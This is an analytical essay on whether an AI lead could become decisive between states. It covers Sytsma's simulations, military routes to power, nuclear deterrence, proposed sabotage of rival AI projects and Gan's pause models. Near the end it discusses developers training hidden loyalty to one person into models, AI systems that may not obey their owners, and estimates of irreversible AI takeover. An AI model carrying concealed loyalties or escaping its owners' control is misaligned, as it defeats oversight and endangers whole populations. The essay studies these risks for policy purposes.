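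| Deployment: how much AI work each side uses | The leader runs out of new uses, the follower imitates, or the leader lacks chips | Better AI is useful for more jobs |
| Hardware: how much capacity each side has to run AI | The follower builds, and know-how spreads | The leader spends extra income on chips and data centres |
| Other capital: buildings and machines | Old equipment wears out faster than the leader's extra income can replace it | The leader invests its extra income |

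Each gap in the model is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A gap of zero means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 1.39 means it has four times as much. If the leader has four times as much, halving the gap reduces its lead to twofold, while doubling the gap increases it to sixteenfold. Doubling the gap again makes the lead 256-fold.

When there is enough hardware, two equations describe the contest over technology and deployment:

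yearly change in technology gap = β × deployment gap − T × technology gap

yearly change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − D × deployment gap

Here β is how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ is how much AI use increases as the technology improves. T and D are the rates at which the two gaps would close on their own. These rates are positive here, although Sytsma writes them as negative numbers. If T is 0.14, for example, the technology gap halves in about five years.

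Hardware becomes a limit when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. The leader then learns only from the AI it can actually run, so the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in the first equation. Hardware has its own equation:

yearly change in hardware gap = μ × income gap − H × hardware gap

where μ is how strongly extra income leads to extra hardware, and H is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself.

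The speed of investment determines how soon the leader gets the full income gain from better AI. Suppose the leader's technology and deployment together make it twice as productive as the follower. If investors immediately supply enough buildings and machines, the leader has twice the follower's income from the start. If they respond slowly, its income starts at 1.6 times the follower's and rises toward double as the new capital accumulates.

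Each simulation gives the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it gains in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model, such as better research institutions. This advantage then fades. Because the equations are linear, the length of the head start affects how large the gap becomes but not whether it eventually grows or shrinks.

### Two ways a lead can feed itself

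With enough hardware, and with a technology gap that tends to close by itself, the leader pulls away if

βρ > TD

The lead grows when learning from use and the extra use that follows from better AI are together stronger than the two forces that close the gaps. If the technology gap is held at 1, the deployment gap settles at ρ/D, which in turn supports a technology gap of βρ/(TD). If this is more than 1, the technology gap grows on every round. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel.

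When hardware is the limit and investors respond quickly, the leader pulls away if

βμ > T(H − μ)

The loop now depends on money. Better AI raises the leader's income, and the leader spends that income on hardware, runs more AI on it and learns from the results. This is Sytsma's hardware moat. Slow investment only delays the outcome.

Neither loop requires AI to improve itself. The model represents an intelligence explosion as a negative T, meaning that a lead in technology directly helps the leader extend it. Under Sytsma's assumptions, the gap then always grows, regardless of hardware and deployment.

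Sytsma gives sets of numbers for several imagined futures. The next table applies the two conditions to two of them, "stable gap" and "development flywheel". A strength above 1 means the loop makes the gap grow.

| | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Closing rates T, D and H | 0.15 each | 0.20 each |
| Learning from use, β | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Better AI increases use, ρ | 0.4 | 0.9 |
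| Income into hardware, μ | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Strength of the flywheel, βρ ÷ TD | 3.6 | 20 |
| Strength of the hardware loop, βμ ÷ T(H − μ) | 0.67 | 4.5 |

While hardware limits the leader, the "stable gap" shrinks so slowly that it takes about 32 years to halve. With the same numbers but enough hardware, the gap doubles roughly every five years. A chip shortage can thus keep the follower from falling further behind, and a leader that overcame the shortage could turn a shrinking lead into a growing one.

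In the "development flywheel" the gap grows in either case. With hardware as the limit, it doubles on a log scale every four and a half years. A twofold lead would become fourfold after four and a half years and sixteenfold after nine, and would pass a hundredfold after about twelve. The gap grows even though all three closing rates are high in this example, so fast copying doesn't guarantee that a follower will catch up.

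The hardware limit is hard to apply to the United States and China because the model uses only the ratio between the two sides. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, but its offices don't use 16 times as much AI, so in the model American deployment would have plenty of room to grow. In 2026, however, American companies are short of chips too, and the model can't represent a shortage that affects both sides.

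### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew most of them at random from wide ranges. He ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of head start and speed of investment, each covering 20 years. The table shows the share of simulations in which the gap tends to close and the share in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's.

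| Head start | Gap closes, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gap closes, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

The gap tends to close in about a fifth of the runs regardless of how long the head start is, as expected from the linear equations. When the gap grows, a longer head start mainly makes it reach 100-fold sooner, and fast investment has a similar effect.

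To open a 100-fold gap within 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. With a gap that large, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire income. Sytsma reports in his companion essay that the median time to reach this gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one. The fastest cases take three years.

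These head starts also give the leader a much larger advantage than their lengths suggest. Sytsma lets the leader's initial advantage in each of the three areas grow by up to 1 on the logarithmic scale for each year of head start. With an average draw of 0.5, a 24-month head start makes the leader's technology 2.7 times as good and its deployment 2.7 times as large, before any feedback or catching up. If investment is fast, the leader's income is then more than seven times the follower's, compared with about 1.3 times for a three-month head start. Neither head start resembles the present American lead, in which a follower's models are seven months behind but its economy is nearly as large.

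### Why the percentages are not probabilities

The range Sytsma chose for technology largely determines the results. The technology gap can by itself shrink at a rate of up to 0.30 a year or grow at up to 0.50. Because the draws are uniform, 62.5 percent of them fall on the growing side, and the gap is certain to widen in all of those runs.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had self-reinforcing technology. That is about 78 percent of the runs expected to have it. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without it, only 82, or between 5 and 6 percent, reached that gap, and in more than half of those 1,500 the gap tended to close. If a quarter of the runs had self-reinforcing technology instead of five-eighths, and the two groups behaved as before, the overall share with a 100-fold gap would fall from 51 percent to about 24 percent.

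Sytsma bases the upper limit of 0.50 on an estimate that AI software doubles in effectiveness every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year on the logarithmic scale. He assumes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, which adds 4.2 to that rate. He then assumes that half of this increase matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying, which leaves about 0.53. Both fractions are guesses. If only an eighth survived, the limit would be about 0.26, and fewer than half of the draws would be self-reinforcing.

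He also treats this number as a growth rate, multiplying it by the existing gap, when the calculation gives the amount by which the gap would widen each year. The model and the calculation agree only when the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. When it is 7.4 times as good, the model makes the gap grow twice as fast as the calculation supports. This exaggerates the largest gaps, but the basic result holds, since a gap that widened by a steady 0.53 a year would still pass 100-fold in under nine years. It is uncertain whether software could keep improving at that pace for so long.

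Some of the other ranges have better support. Sytsma bases the closing rate for deployment on smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. The share of output that goes into AI hardware ranges from 0.3 percent, roughly the level of global cloud spending in 2025, to 10 percent, something like a wartime effort. But he found no historical basis for β or ρ, the two parameters that drive the flywheel, so he let each vary from 0 to 1. He also drew all the parameters independently. In practice they may be linked, because a leader that deploys AI widely gives its rivals more to copy.

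The leader doesn't always dominate in divergent runs, either. In between 16 and 38 percent of runs, the gap grew but stayed below 100-fold, and the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. By Forethought's figures, American output is already about 25 percent higher than Chinese output, and that lead isn't generally considered decisive. Sytsma's definition still counts these runs as a decisive economic advantage, even though a real follower would have decades to respond.

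The simulations still show that a gap can widen without an intelligence explosion, and that it usually does so through hardware. Of the 82 runs that reached a 100-fold gap without one, 80 did so through the hardware loop and two through the flywheel. A flywheel usually comes to need more hardware than the leader has, and its growth then depends on how much income the leader spends on chips.

### Can the follower still intervene?

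Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts when the leader's income reaches five times its own. He took the runs that would otherwise have ended in a 100-fold gap and applied one of two policies for the rest of the 20 years. Under "full-stack denial", the follower slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, for instance by cutting off supplies. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards or rules on what governments may buy.

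| Policy | Strength | 100-fold gap avoided, with intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial did not prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years with an intelligence explosion and 6.9 years without one. The results without an explosion are based on only about 80 runs.

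Denial works better than containment because it weakens the hardware loop, which is the loop that matters. Containment mostly reduces ρ and raises D, and neither is in the condition for that loop. With the "development flywheel" numbers, medium containment lowers the loop's strength only from 4.5 to about 4. Medium denial lowers it to 1.7 and strong denial to just over 1, where the gap barely grows.

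The poor results against an intelligence explosion partly reflect how mild the policies are. Strong denial lowers the self-reinforcing growth rate of the technology gap by 0.06 a year. That rate can be anything up to 0.50, so a cut of 0.06 eliminates it in about 12 percent of draws, close to the 11.5 percent of cases in which the policy worked. Sytsma didn't test much larger changes, such as a blockade or sabotage that halted most of the leader's research, so his results don't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible to stop.

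Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. With an intelligence explosion, acting early raises the success rate of strong denial from 11.5 percent to about a quarter. Without one, force matters more than timing in his results. At the same fivefold gap, moving from weak to strong denial raises the success rate from 30 to 93 percent, while strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points he tried.

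It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose such a policy. It would need control over something the leader couldn't replace, as China has with some magnets and raw materials. The model includes no cost to the follower and no retaliation. The follower could afford the policy more easily early on, but would have to adopt it before it could be sure the gap would grow.

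### Allies, lost control and human workers

Sytsma's two blocs cannot gain or lose allies, but much depends on the size of a coalition, as Forethought argues. Five countries, each with a fifth of the leader's income, could match it by acting together. The leader could also recruit the follower's trading partners. Sytsma also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. If they did not, the bloc that deployed them fastest might suffer the most damage, which would make a large lead in deployment a weakness.

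Assuming that AI can completely replace human workers makes it easier for a lead to grow from the start. Sytsma relaxes this assumption in an appendix, where AI and people do partly different work. Adding AI then has little effect while people do most of the work, so the feedback is weak at first and strengthens as AI does more of it.

This makes slow adoption more important than it is in the simulations. With the "stable gap" numbers and enough hardware, the flywheel has a strength of 3.6. If its strength is proportional to AI's contribution to labour, as the appendix implies, it stays below 1 until AI contributes about 28 percent. The gap shrinks until that point and grows afterwards. A follower could therefore see its rival's lead narrow for years and wrongly conclude that the danger had passed.

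Analysts can't tell from the steady seven-month gap between Chinese and American models which side of such a threshold the two countries are on. The gap measures only technology, and it would look the same whether American firms were learning a great deal from wide use of AI or staying ahead because they had more chips. To distinguish these cases, analysts would need to measure β, the amount by which a given amount of use improves the next model. Sytsma had no data on this parameter.

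## Can a leader gain control before its industry has changed?

A leader could gain control without a larger economy if it could use AI to disarm its rivals or take over its own government while most offices and factories still worked as they do today. How soon it could do this depends on what it must first build or reorganise. The table lists six routes, ordered roughly from the least deployment required to the most.

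| Route to power | What it needs besides the AI | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Installed chips and a way into the target | Isolated systems |
| Intelligence analysis | Satellite images, sensor data, intercepted messages | Building sensors for what present ones miss |
| Persuasion | Access to an audience | People's distrust |
| Weapons research | Laboratories and test sites | Tests, then factories |
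| Conventional forces | Weapons, supplies and trained units | Production and reorganisation |
| Control of a government from within | AI at work in ministries, police and army | Adoption by the state |

Cyber operations can start soonest, because the developer can run the attacking model on chips it already has. The models are also improving fast. In the British and American government tests of July 2026, the best American models completed most of a simulated network attack. Military systems are harder targets. The political scientist Alex Weisiger examines them in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that even a very capable AI has no reliable way into an "air-gapped" system, one with no connection to outside networks. He adds that cyberattacks have not disabled Ukrainian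 society, although Russia has had every reason to use all its cyber weapons.

The damage may not last, either. James Fearon, another political scientist, considers an attack on a country's nuclear command network in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House. He argues that the victim could eventually restore the network, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or overthrow the government before then. A leader that relied on hacking would still need forces ready to exploit the disruption.

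Intelligence agencies could also run a better model immediately on the images and messages they already hold. But no model can find a submarine that left no trace in the data, and building more sensors takes time. There is little public evidence on how fast AI is improving this work.

Persuasion requires little new infrastructure because the audience is already online. Fearon expects AGI to make propaganda more effective, but thinks it would mostly deepen distrust and division, as social media already has. Weisiger doubts that any message could persuade soldiers or officials to act against their core interests, and people who suspected that a foreign AI wrote the message might resist harder. An AI that is good at changing strangers' opinions could therefore weaken a rival government long before it could make that government obey.

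Weapons research produces designs quickly, but building the weapons is slow, as the United States found during its nuclear monopoly. Fearon's example is a brilliant plan for drone swarms, which would still require factories and thousands of small decisions about how to make and use the drones. Biological weapons are a partial exception because a self-spreading disease would not need a large factory, but a state that used one would risk infecting its own people.

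Conventional forces need even more time. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the same collection, assumes that armies and large economies would take more than a few years after AGI arrives to integrate it widely. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, conclude that exploiting AI might require the American military to change important parts of how it operates.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive lead

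Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known argument that a short lead could be enough. The argument is that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the cleverest people, would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner next argues that a lead of a few decades in military technology wins wars outright. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

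At a century of progress per decade, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20-to-30-year technological gap in the Gulf War. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by seven months, which would equal only about six years. The Gulf War comparison also has the same weakness as Kokotajlo's naval analogy, because the coalition had already built its smart bombs and night sights, while an AI leader might have only the designs.

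*Situational Awareness* fills this gap with industrial growth. Robots would build more robot factories, the leader's economy would grow by tens of percent a year, and the leader could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. That may well be right, but on this account the leader wins only after the industrial explosion, which gives rivals years to respond.

Only one of Aschenbrenner's premises would let the leader win before its industry had changed. If AI progress were fast enough, he writes, a lead of months might be enough, and the first superintelligences might be decisive "even before being broadly deployed". They could shut down enemy forces by hacking, threaten every opposing leader with a limited number of drones, or design new biological weapons. He introduces this possibility with "perhaps" and gives it only one sentence. It also depends on the enemy being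 unable to respond, but a government that feared for its leaders' lives could order its forces in advance to retaliate if those leaders died.

### The limits of cleverness and speed in war

Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring military advantages, but expects the advantage of being first to be smaller than people suppose. His first reason is that intelligent opponents make themselves unpredictable. Suppose a general can attack by three roads and chooses one by secretly rolling a die. A defender who can guard only one road will guard the right one a third of the time, however intelligent they are. As Fearon notes about a similar case, AI cannot foresee the choice until the order goes out.

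Great victories have also involved gambles. Germany defeated France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have surrounded the attacking army. Weisiger thinks AGI might identify the best gamble available without removing the risk. A newly deployed military AI could also have blind spots that an enemy would look for and exploit.

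He then considers whether speed might let swarms of drones overwhelm a defence before people could react. In Ukraine, each advance in drones has led the other side to develop jammers or simply hang up nets. Modern firepower also destroys equipment quickly, so an army built around AI would need a constant supply of new machines, and its factories would limit what it could do. Even a complete victory on the battlefield might not give the winner political control. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the kind of government it wanted.

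This is a strong answer to the idea that better AI would win a war by itself, but it is weaker if the leader's AI keeps improving. Ukraine and Russia have had time to copy and counter each other's inventions because both sides rely on human designers. If the leader fielded a new kind of drone every week and the follower needed three months to find a defence, the follower would always be defending against weapons the leader no longer used. But the leader would need factories that could switch designs every week, so this scenario also requires a change in industry.

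### Could AI find every submarine and mobile missile?

Even a leader that could win any conventional war would have to consider nuclear retaliation. Nuclear states hide part of their arsenal in submarines or on mobile launchers so that they can strike back after a surprise attack. Fearon argues that this ability makes relative size matter much less. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it fairly secure against invasion. In his view, a country with AGI could not conquer a state able to destroy some of its cities, even after enormous economic growth.

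*Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence will remove the protection of nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, and millions of tiny drones could sneak in and sabotage the weapons. Missile defences could shoot down any missiles that were still launched. The essay cites Iran's attack on Israel, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles. But at that rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would still get through, and they could destroy three cities.

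The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at the same moment. Suppose a country has 100 separate launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9 percent chance for each, there is almost one chance in ten that at least one survives. In reality the chances would be linked, because one hack might disable many launchers together and one mistake about their location might leave them all intact.

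Fearon's strongest point is that nobody could rehearse such an attack. It would depend on thousands of sensors, missiles and people working as planned on the first attempt, so even a superintelligent planner would struggle to tell its government how likely success was. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that a defender with enough decoys could make it impossible for any computer to combine the data from so many sensors. That claim is harder to rely on, because a problem that no computer can solve perfectly may still have a good approximate solution.

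The country under threat could also respond. It could isolate its command systems more thoroughly, add decoys or keep bombers in the air. If AI made submarines easy to detect anywhere in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai respectively, where enemy submarine hunters could not follow. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

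Some of these responses take years, as do the leader's drones and sensors. The defender can probably make decoys faster than the leader can build the means to find every real weapon, at least while both rely on ordinary factories. Aschenbrenner's version, with thousands of interceptors for each missile, becomes more plausible after an industrial explosion.

Nuclear weapons would still leave much unprotected. Most countries have none, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize territory that matters less to a nuclear-armed opponent. In a crisis over something both sides value, he expects the result to depend on which side will accept more risk of nuclear war. A leader might also wrongly believe that a first strike would work. Fearon thinks a planned strike based on that belief is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike first.

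### Sabotage while there is still time

If a rival believes that the leader will eventually dominate it, the deployment lag is its last chance to intervene. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of such intervention as a deterrent, in a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return, but under MAIM rivals would act before the danger arrived instead of retaliating after an attack.

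The deterrence proposal relies on slow construction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time a developer needs for research. Rivals could begin with limited cyberattacks and do more only if the project continued. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement.

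In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney takes China as the follower and splits the prediction into three claims, each with a rough probability. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these estimates gives about 25 percent. Delaney notes that the claims are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

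Critics doubt that the threat would work. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective, because rivals can't see each other's progress clearly, may not know who attacked them and can't be sure of retaliating. *Refining MAIM*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, adds that nobody could monitor the proposed limits and that the threats may not be believable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it, and that vague limits often deter. American generals, for example, have never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

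Hendrycks and Khoja's reply deals well with retaliation but less well with secrecy. A saboteur may not need its victim to know who attacked, but a victim that guesses wrong could strike an uninvolved country. A rival also has to know that an intelligence recursion has begun, which is difficult when it happens inside an unreleased model. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave no time to react.

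Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage provides little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that repeated sabotage would at least force the leader to spend money on protection and push it towards less dangerous methods. They make a good case that sabotage would slow a determined leader, but they give up much of the claim that the threat alone would stop one.

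A follower may also prefer not to attack the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because it expects to use the technology more effectively. It would then concentrate on stealing American research and have no reason to bomb the laboratories that produced it. Delaney likewise lists confidence in catching up among the reasons not to attack. That confidence might be misplaced if the follower had too few chips to run what it copied.

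### Riding out the race

Frelinger and Mueller would rather make attacks less useful than threaten to attack. In their "AGI Rideout" strategy, published in April 2026, they propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against the new military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. The United States would try to avoid disaster whichever way the AI race went and to keep its options open afterwards, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

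Mueller's chapter explains that such protection could involve spreading out data centres, keeping spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries, and making sure that no single failure stops everything. Unlike a threat, these measures work even if the attacker doubts the defender's resolve. But the defender has to pay for them in advance, and an enemy can look for whatever remains unprotected. Chip plants take two to four years to build, so a government that waited for a crisis before adding spare capacity would be too late.

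*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) also argues for putting resilience at the centre of national AI strategy. Resilience is most valuable if deployment is slow, because a country that survives the early years intact can still compete in the later ones. It would help less if the first superintelligence could disarm everyone within weeks.

### Does a slow build-out invite attack?

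A large data centre takes about two years to build, and rivals can watch the construction from space. Sarah Kreps argues in Kreps and colleagues that this visibility could be stabilising, because the greatest danger comes from not knowing how far a rival has got. But rivals can tell from the building only how much computing power the leader will have, not whether the model inside is a better office assistant or a superintelligence.

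A slow transition also gives a frightened rival time to respond. *Situational Awareness* predicts strong incentives to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy has turned its AI into physical power, such as missile defences or drones. Delaney thinks the danger is greatest if the transition takes months to years, because China would then have both a reason to act and time to do it. A transition lasting days would be over before China noticed, and one lasting decades might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

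Whether a follower attacks a construction site that it can see for two years depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose sabotage would halve the leader's chance of gaining permanent control but bring a 10 percent risk of a major war, and the follower considers the two outcomes equally bad. If it puts the chance of permanent control at 30 percent, sabotage would cut that to 15 percent and add the 10 percent risk of war, lowering its total risk to about 25 percent, so it would attack. If it expects to catch up and puts the chance at only 10 percent, sabotage would raise its total risk to about 15 percent, so it would wait.

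Mueller stresses that beliefs therefore matter as much as the real pace of deployment. He cites Japan, which started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that governments convinced of a winner-takes-all race would rush to launch unsafe AGI ahead of their rivals. If Weisiger and Fearon are right that the winner could not take all, persuading governments of this would reduce the danger without changing the technology.

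How the leader protects itself could also alarm its rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy fortification as a sign of hostile intent, while the Rideout strategy calls for more resilience. Mueller mentions that a country could instead deliberately leave its AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure its rivals. Few governments would accept that for their most valuable industry. Spare capacity in several allied countries would be easier to accept, and it looks less like preparation for a surprise than a data centre under a mountain does. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, rather than threatening to attack.

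### Seizing power at home

A rival that catches up can protect itself from a foreign leader, but not the people who live under that leader. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines this danger. Fearon summarises it as the risk that the heads of AI projects, heads of state or military officials create an AI workforce loyal to one person, possibly in ways that are hard to detect. That workforce might also control armies of robots and drones.

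People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *Situational Awareness* describes how AI could remove this limit. A single ruler could control robotic soldiers and police that always obeyed, while other AI systems searched the population for signs of dissent. Neither a coup nor a popular uprising could then remove the ruler.

How soon this could happen depends on whether the loyalty is open or hidden. A president who openly wanted an obedient robot army would have to wait for factories to build it, and a legislature could refuse to fund it. If a developer instead trained hidden loyalty into a model before release, ministries and armies would install it themselves as they adopted the model for ordinary work. Rapid adoption helps a country compete abroad, but it would also leave less time to discover the hidden loyalty. A coup also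 needs far fewer machines than a war, since the plotters already live in the country they want to control.

If a coup succeeded in the country leading in AI, a rival country catching up would not undo it. Suppose an executive takes over the leading country in month 9 and a rival country matches its AI in month 12. The rival might then be safe from conquest, but it could not easily restore the old government, because the country's nuclear weapons would now protect its new ruler from invasion.

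Aschenbrenner wants the United States to stay ahead so that no dictator can use superintelligence in this way, and he trusts the US constitution to restrain American leaders. That trust is reasonable as long as an illegal order takes thousands of people to carry out, any of whom can refuse, but much less reasonable once machines have replaced them.

Delaney suggests that the United States could require its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. A similar rule could protect a country's own constitution. It would have to be in place before the army and police came to depend on AI. People outside the ruler's control would also have to inspect the systems and approve every later change, since anyone able to retrain a system alone could remove the rule.

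## Does delay make an agreement between rivals easier?

A delay between inventing advanced AI and using it widely gives rivals time to negotiate. It can also make cheating on a deal less rewarding, because a country that secretly gains a few months' lead can do little with it if its industry needs years to change. But if developers can hide finished models, a rival may break a deal long before anyone notices.

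### How long can a leader stop alone?

The simplest form of restraint needs no agreement, because the leader just stops. Gan models what happens next with an equation whose simplest version is

follower's progress per month = *a* + *δ* × gap

where, as before, *a* is the follower's own research and *δ* is the share of the gap that it copies each month. If the gap was *G* at the halt, then after *t* months it is

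gap = (*G* + *a*/*δ*) × e^(−*δt*) − *a*/*δ*

This reaches zero after ln(1 + *u*)/*δ* months, where *u* = *δG*/*a* compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing this catch-up time by the leader's original lead, *G*/(*a* + *δG*), gives

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

If the follower copies almost nothing, *u* is close to zero and the ratio is about 1, so a six-month lead lasts about six months. The more the follower has relied on copying, the more it slows down over the last stretch, which it has to cover without copying. In Gan's calibration, copying supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, which makes *u* about 4.4. The ratio is then 5.4 × 1.69 ÷ 4.4, or 2.07, so stopping roughly doubles the time the lead lasts.

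In the full model, research on both sides speeds up as computing power grows and AI improves. The leader sped up during the last six months, so the follower would need 7.7 months to cover the same gap at its own starting speed. The formula then gives a catch-up time of 15.9 months, but the follower needs only 12 because its own research speeds up too.

Gan chose the rate of copying to produce the assumed 12 months, and nobody has measured that rate. If 12 months were right but the lead were eight months instead of six, copying would supply only 58 percent of the follower's progress under the simple formula. If the lead were four months, copying would supply 94 percent.

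The calibration may also give the follower too little research of its own. It sets the follower's research speed at 13 percent of the leader's. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, so 13 percent of the speed takes only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power. China has about a sixteenth of America's computing power, or 6 percent, which would give it a quarter of the leader's speed, about twice the calibrated figure. In the closest case in the paper, a leader with the same six-month lead can stop for only 9.1 months before the follower catches up.

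A leader can also slow down without stopping. It stays ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because the follower has nothing left to copy once the two are level. In the calibration, this requires less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with 50 percent at full speed. If the leader uses only 0.5 percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Even a leader that stays ahead loses part of its lead, which leaves it less time if it later wants to stop.

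If only the leader stops, that also does nothing to make the follower's AI safer. The calibration takes its risk estimates from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. In that example, going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the follower racing as well, Gan puts the global risk at 80 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader, with safety research continuing, cuts this to 29 percent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the risk is still 94 percent.

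Even a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79 percent risk if the follower's less careful programme then runs to completion. A pause would therefore do much more good if both countries also agreed on what safety research to do during it.

### What would each side gain from stopping together?

Gan built a second model, a game between two countries, to find out when they would agree to stop and keep their word. It is meant to test proposals such as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence together. The table shows what each country receives before paying for any monitoring.

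| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These payoffs are based on the assumption that each country values survival at 1 and complete strategic control at 4, and expects half the control unless one side gets ahead unopposed. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if only one does and 40 percent if neither does. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Survival with half the control is worth 1 + 2 = 3, so each country receives 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both develop AI.

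Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not the other pauses, so both advance and each loses 1.5. Either would give up at most this much for inspections that made a joint pause work.

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both receive the racing payoff of 1.0. A country tempted to cheat therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0, and will comply if inspectors have at least a 32 percent chance of catching it. They must do so within the response window, the time a country has to react after its rival secretly resumes development. When the follower cheats, the window is its catch-up time minus however long the leader needs to restart. The inspections needed are

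discoveries per month = 0.383 ÷ response window in months

where 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5), the logarithm of the gain from undetected cheating divided by the gain from cooperation, both measured from the racing payoff.

With a 12-month window, inspectors would need to be able to uncover a secret programme in 31 months on average. At Gan's assumed price, inspections this good cost each country 0.86, well below the 1.5 it gains. If the window is shorter than 6.9 months, the cost exceeds 1.5 and the countries refuse to pay.

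With a 32 percent chance of detection, a country that cheated would escape detection 68 percent of the time. Few governments would trust their security to those odds, even if a perfectly rational rival had no reason to cheat. A 90 percent chance of detection within 12 months would cost each country about 5.2 at the same price, more than three times what it gains from the deal.

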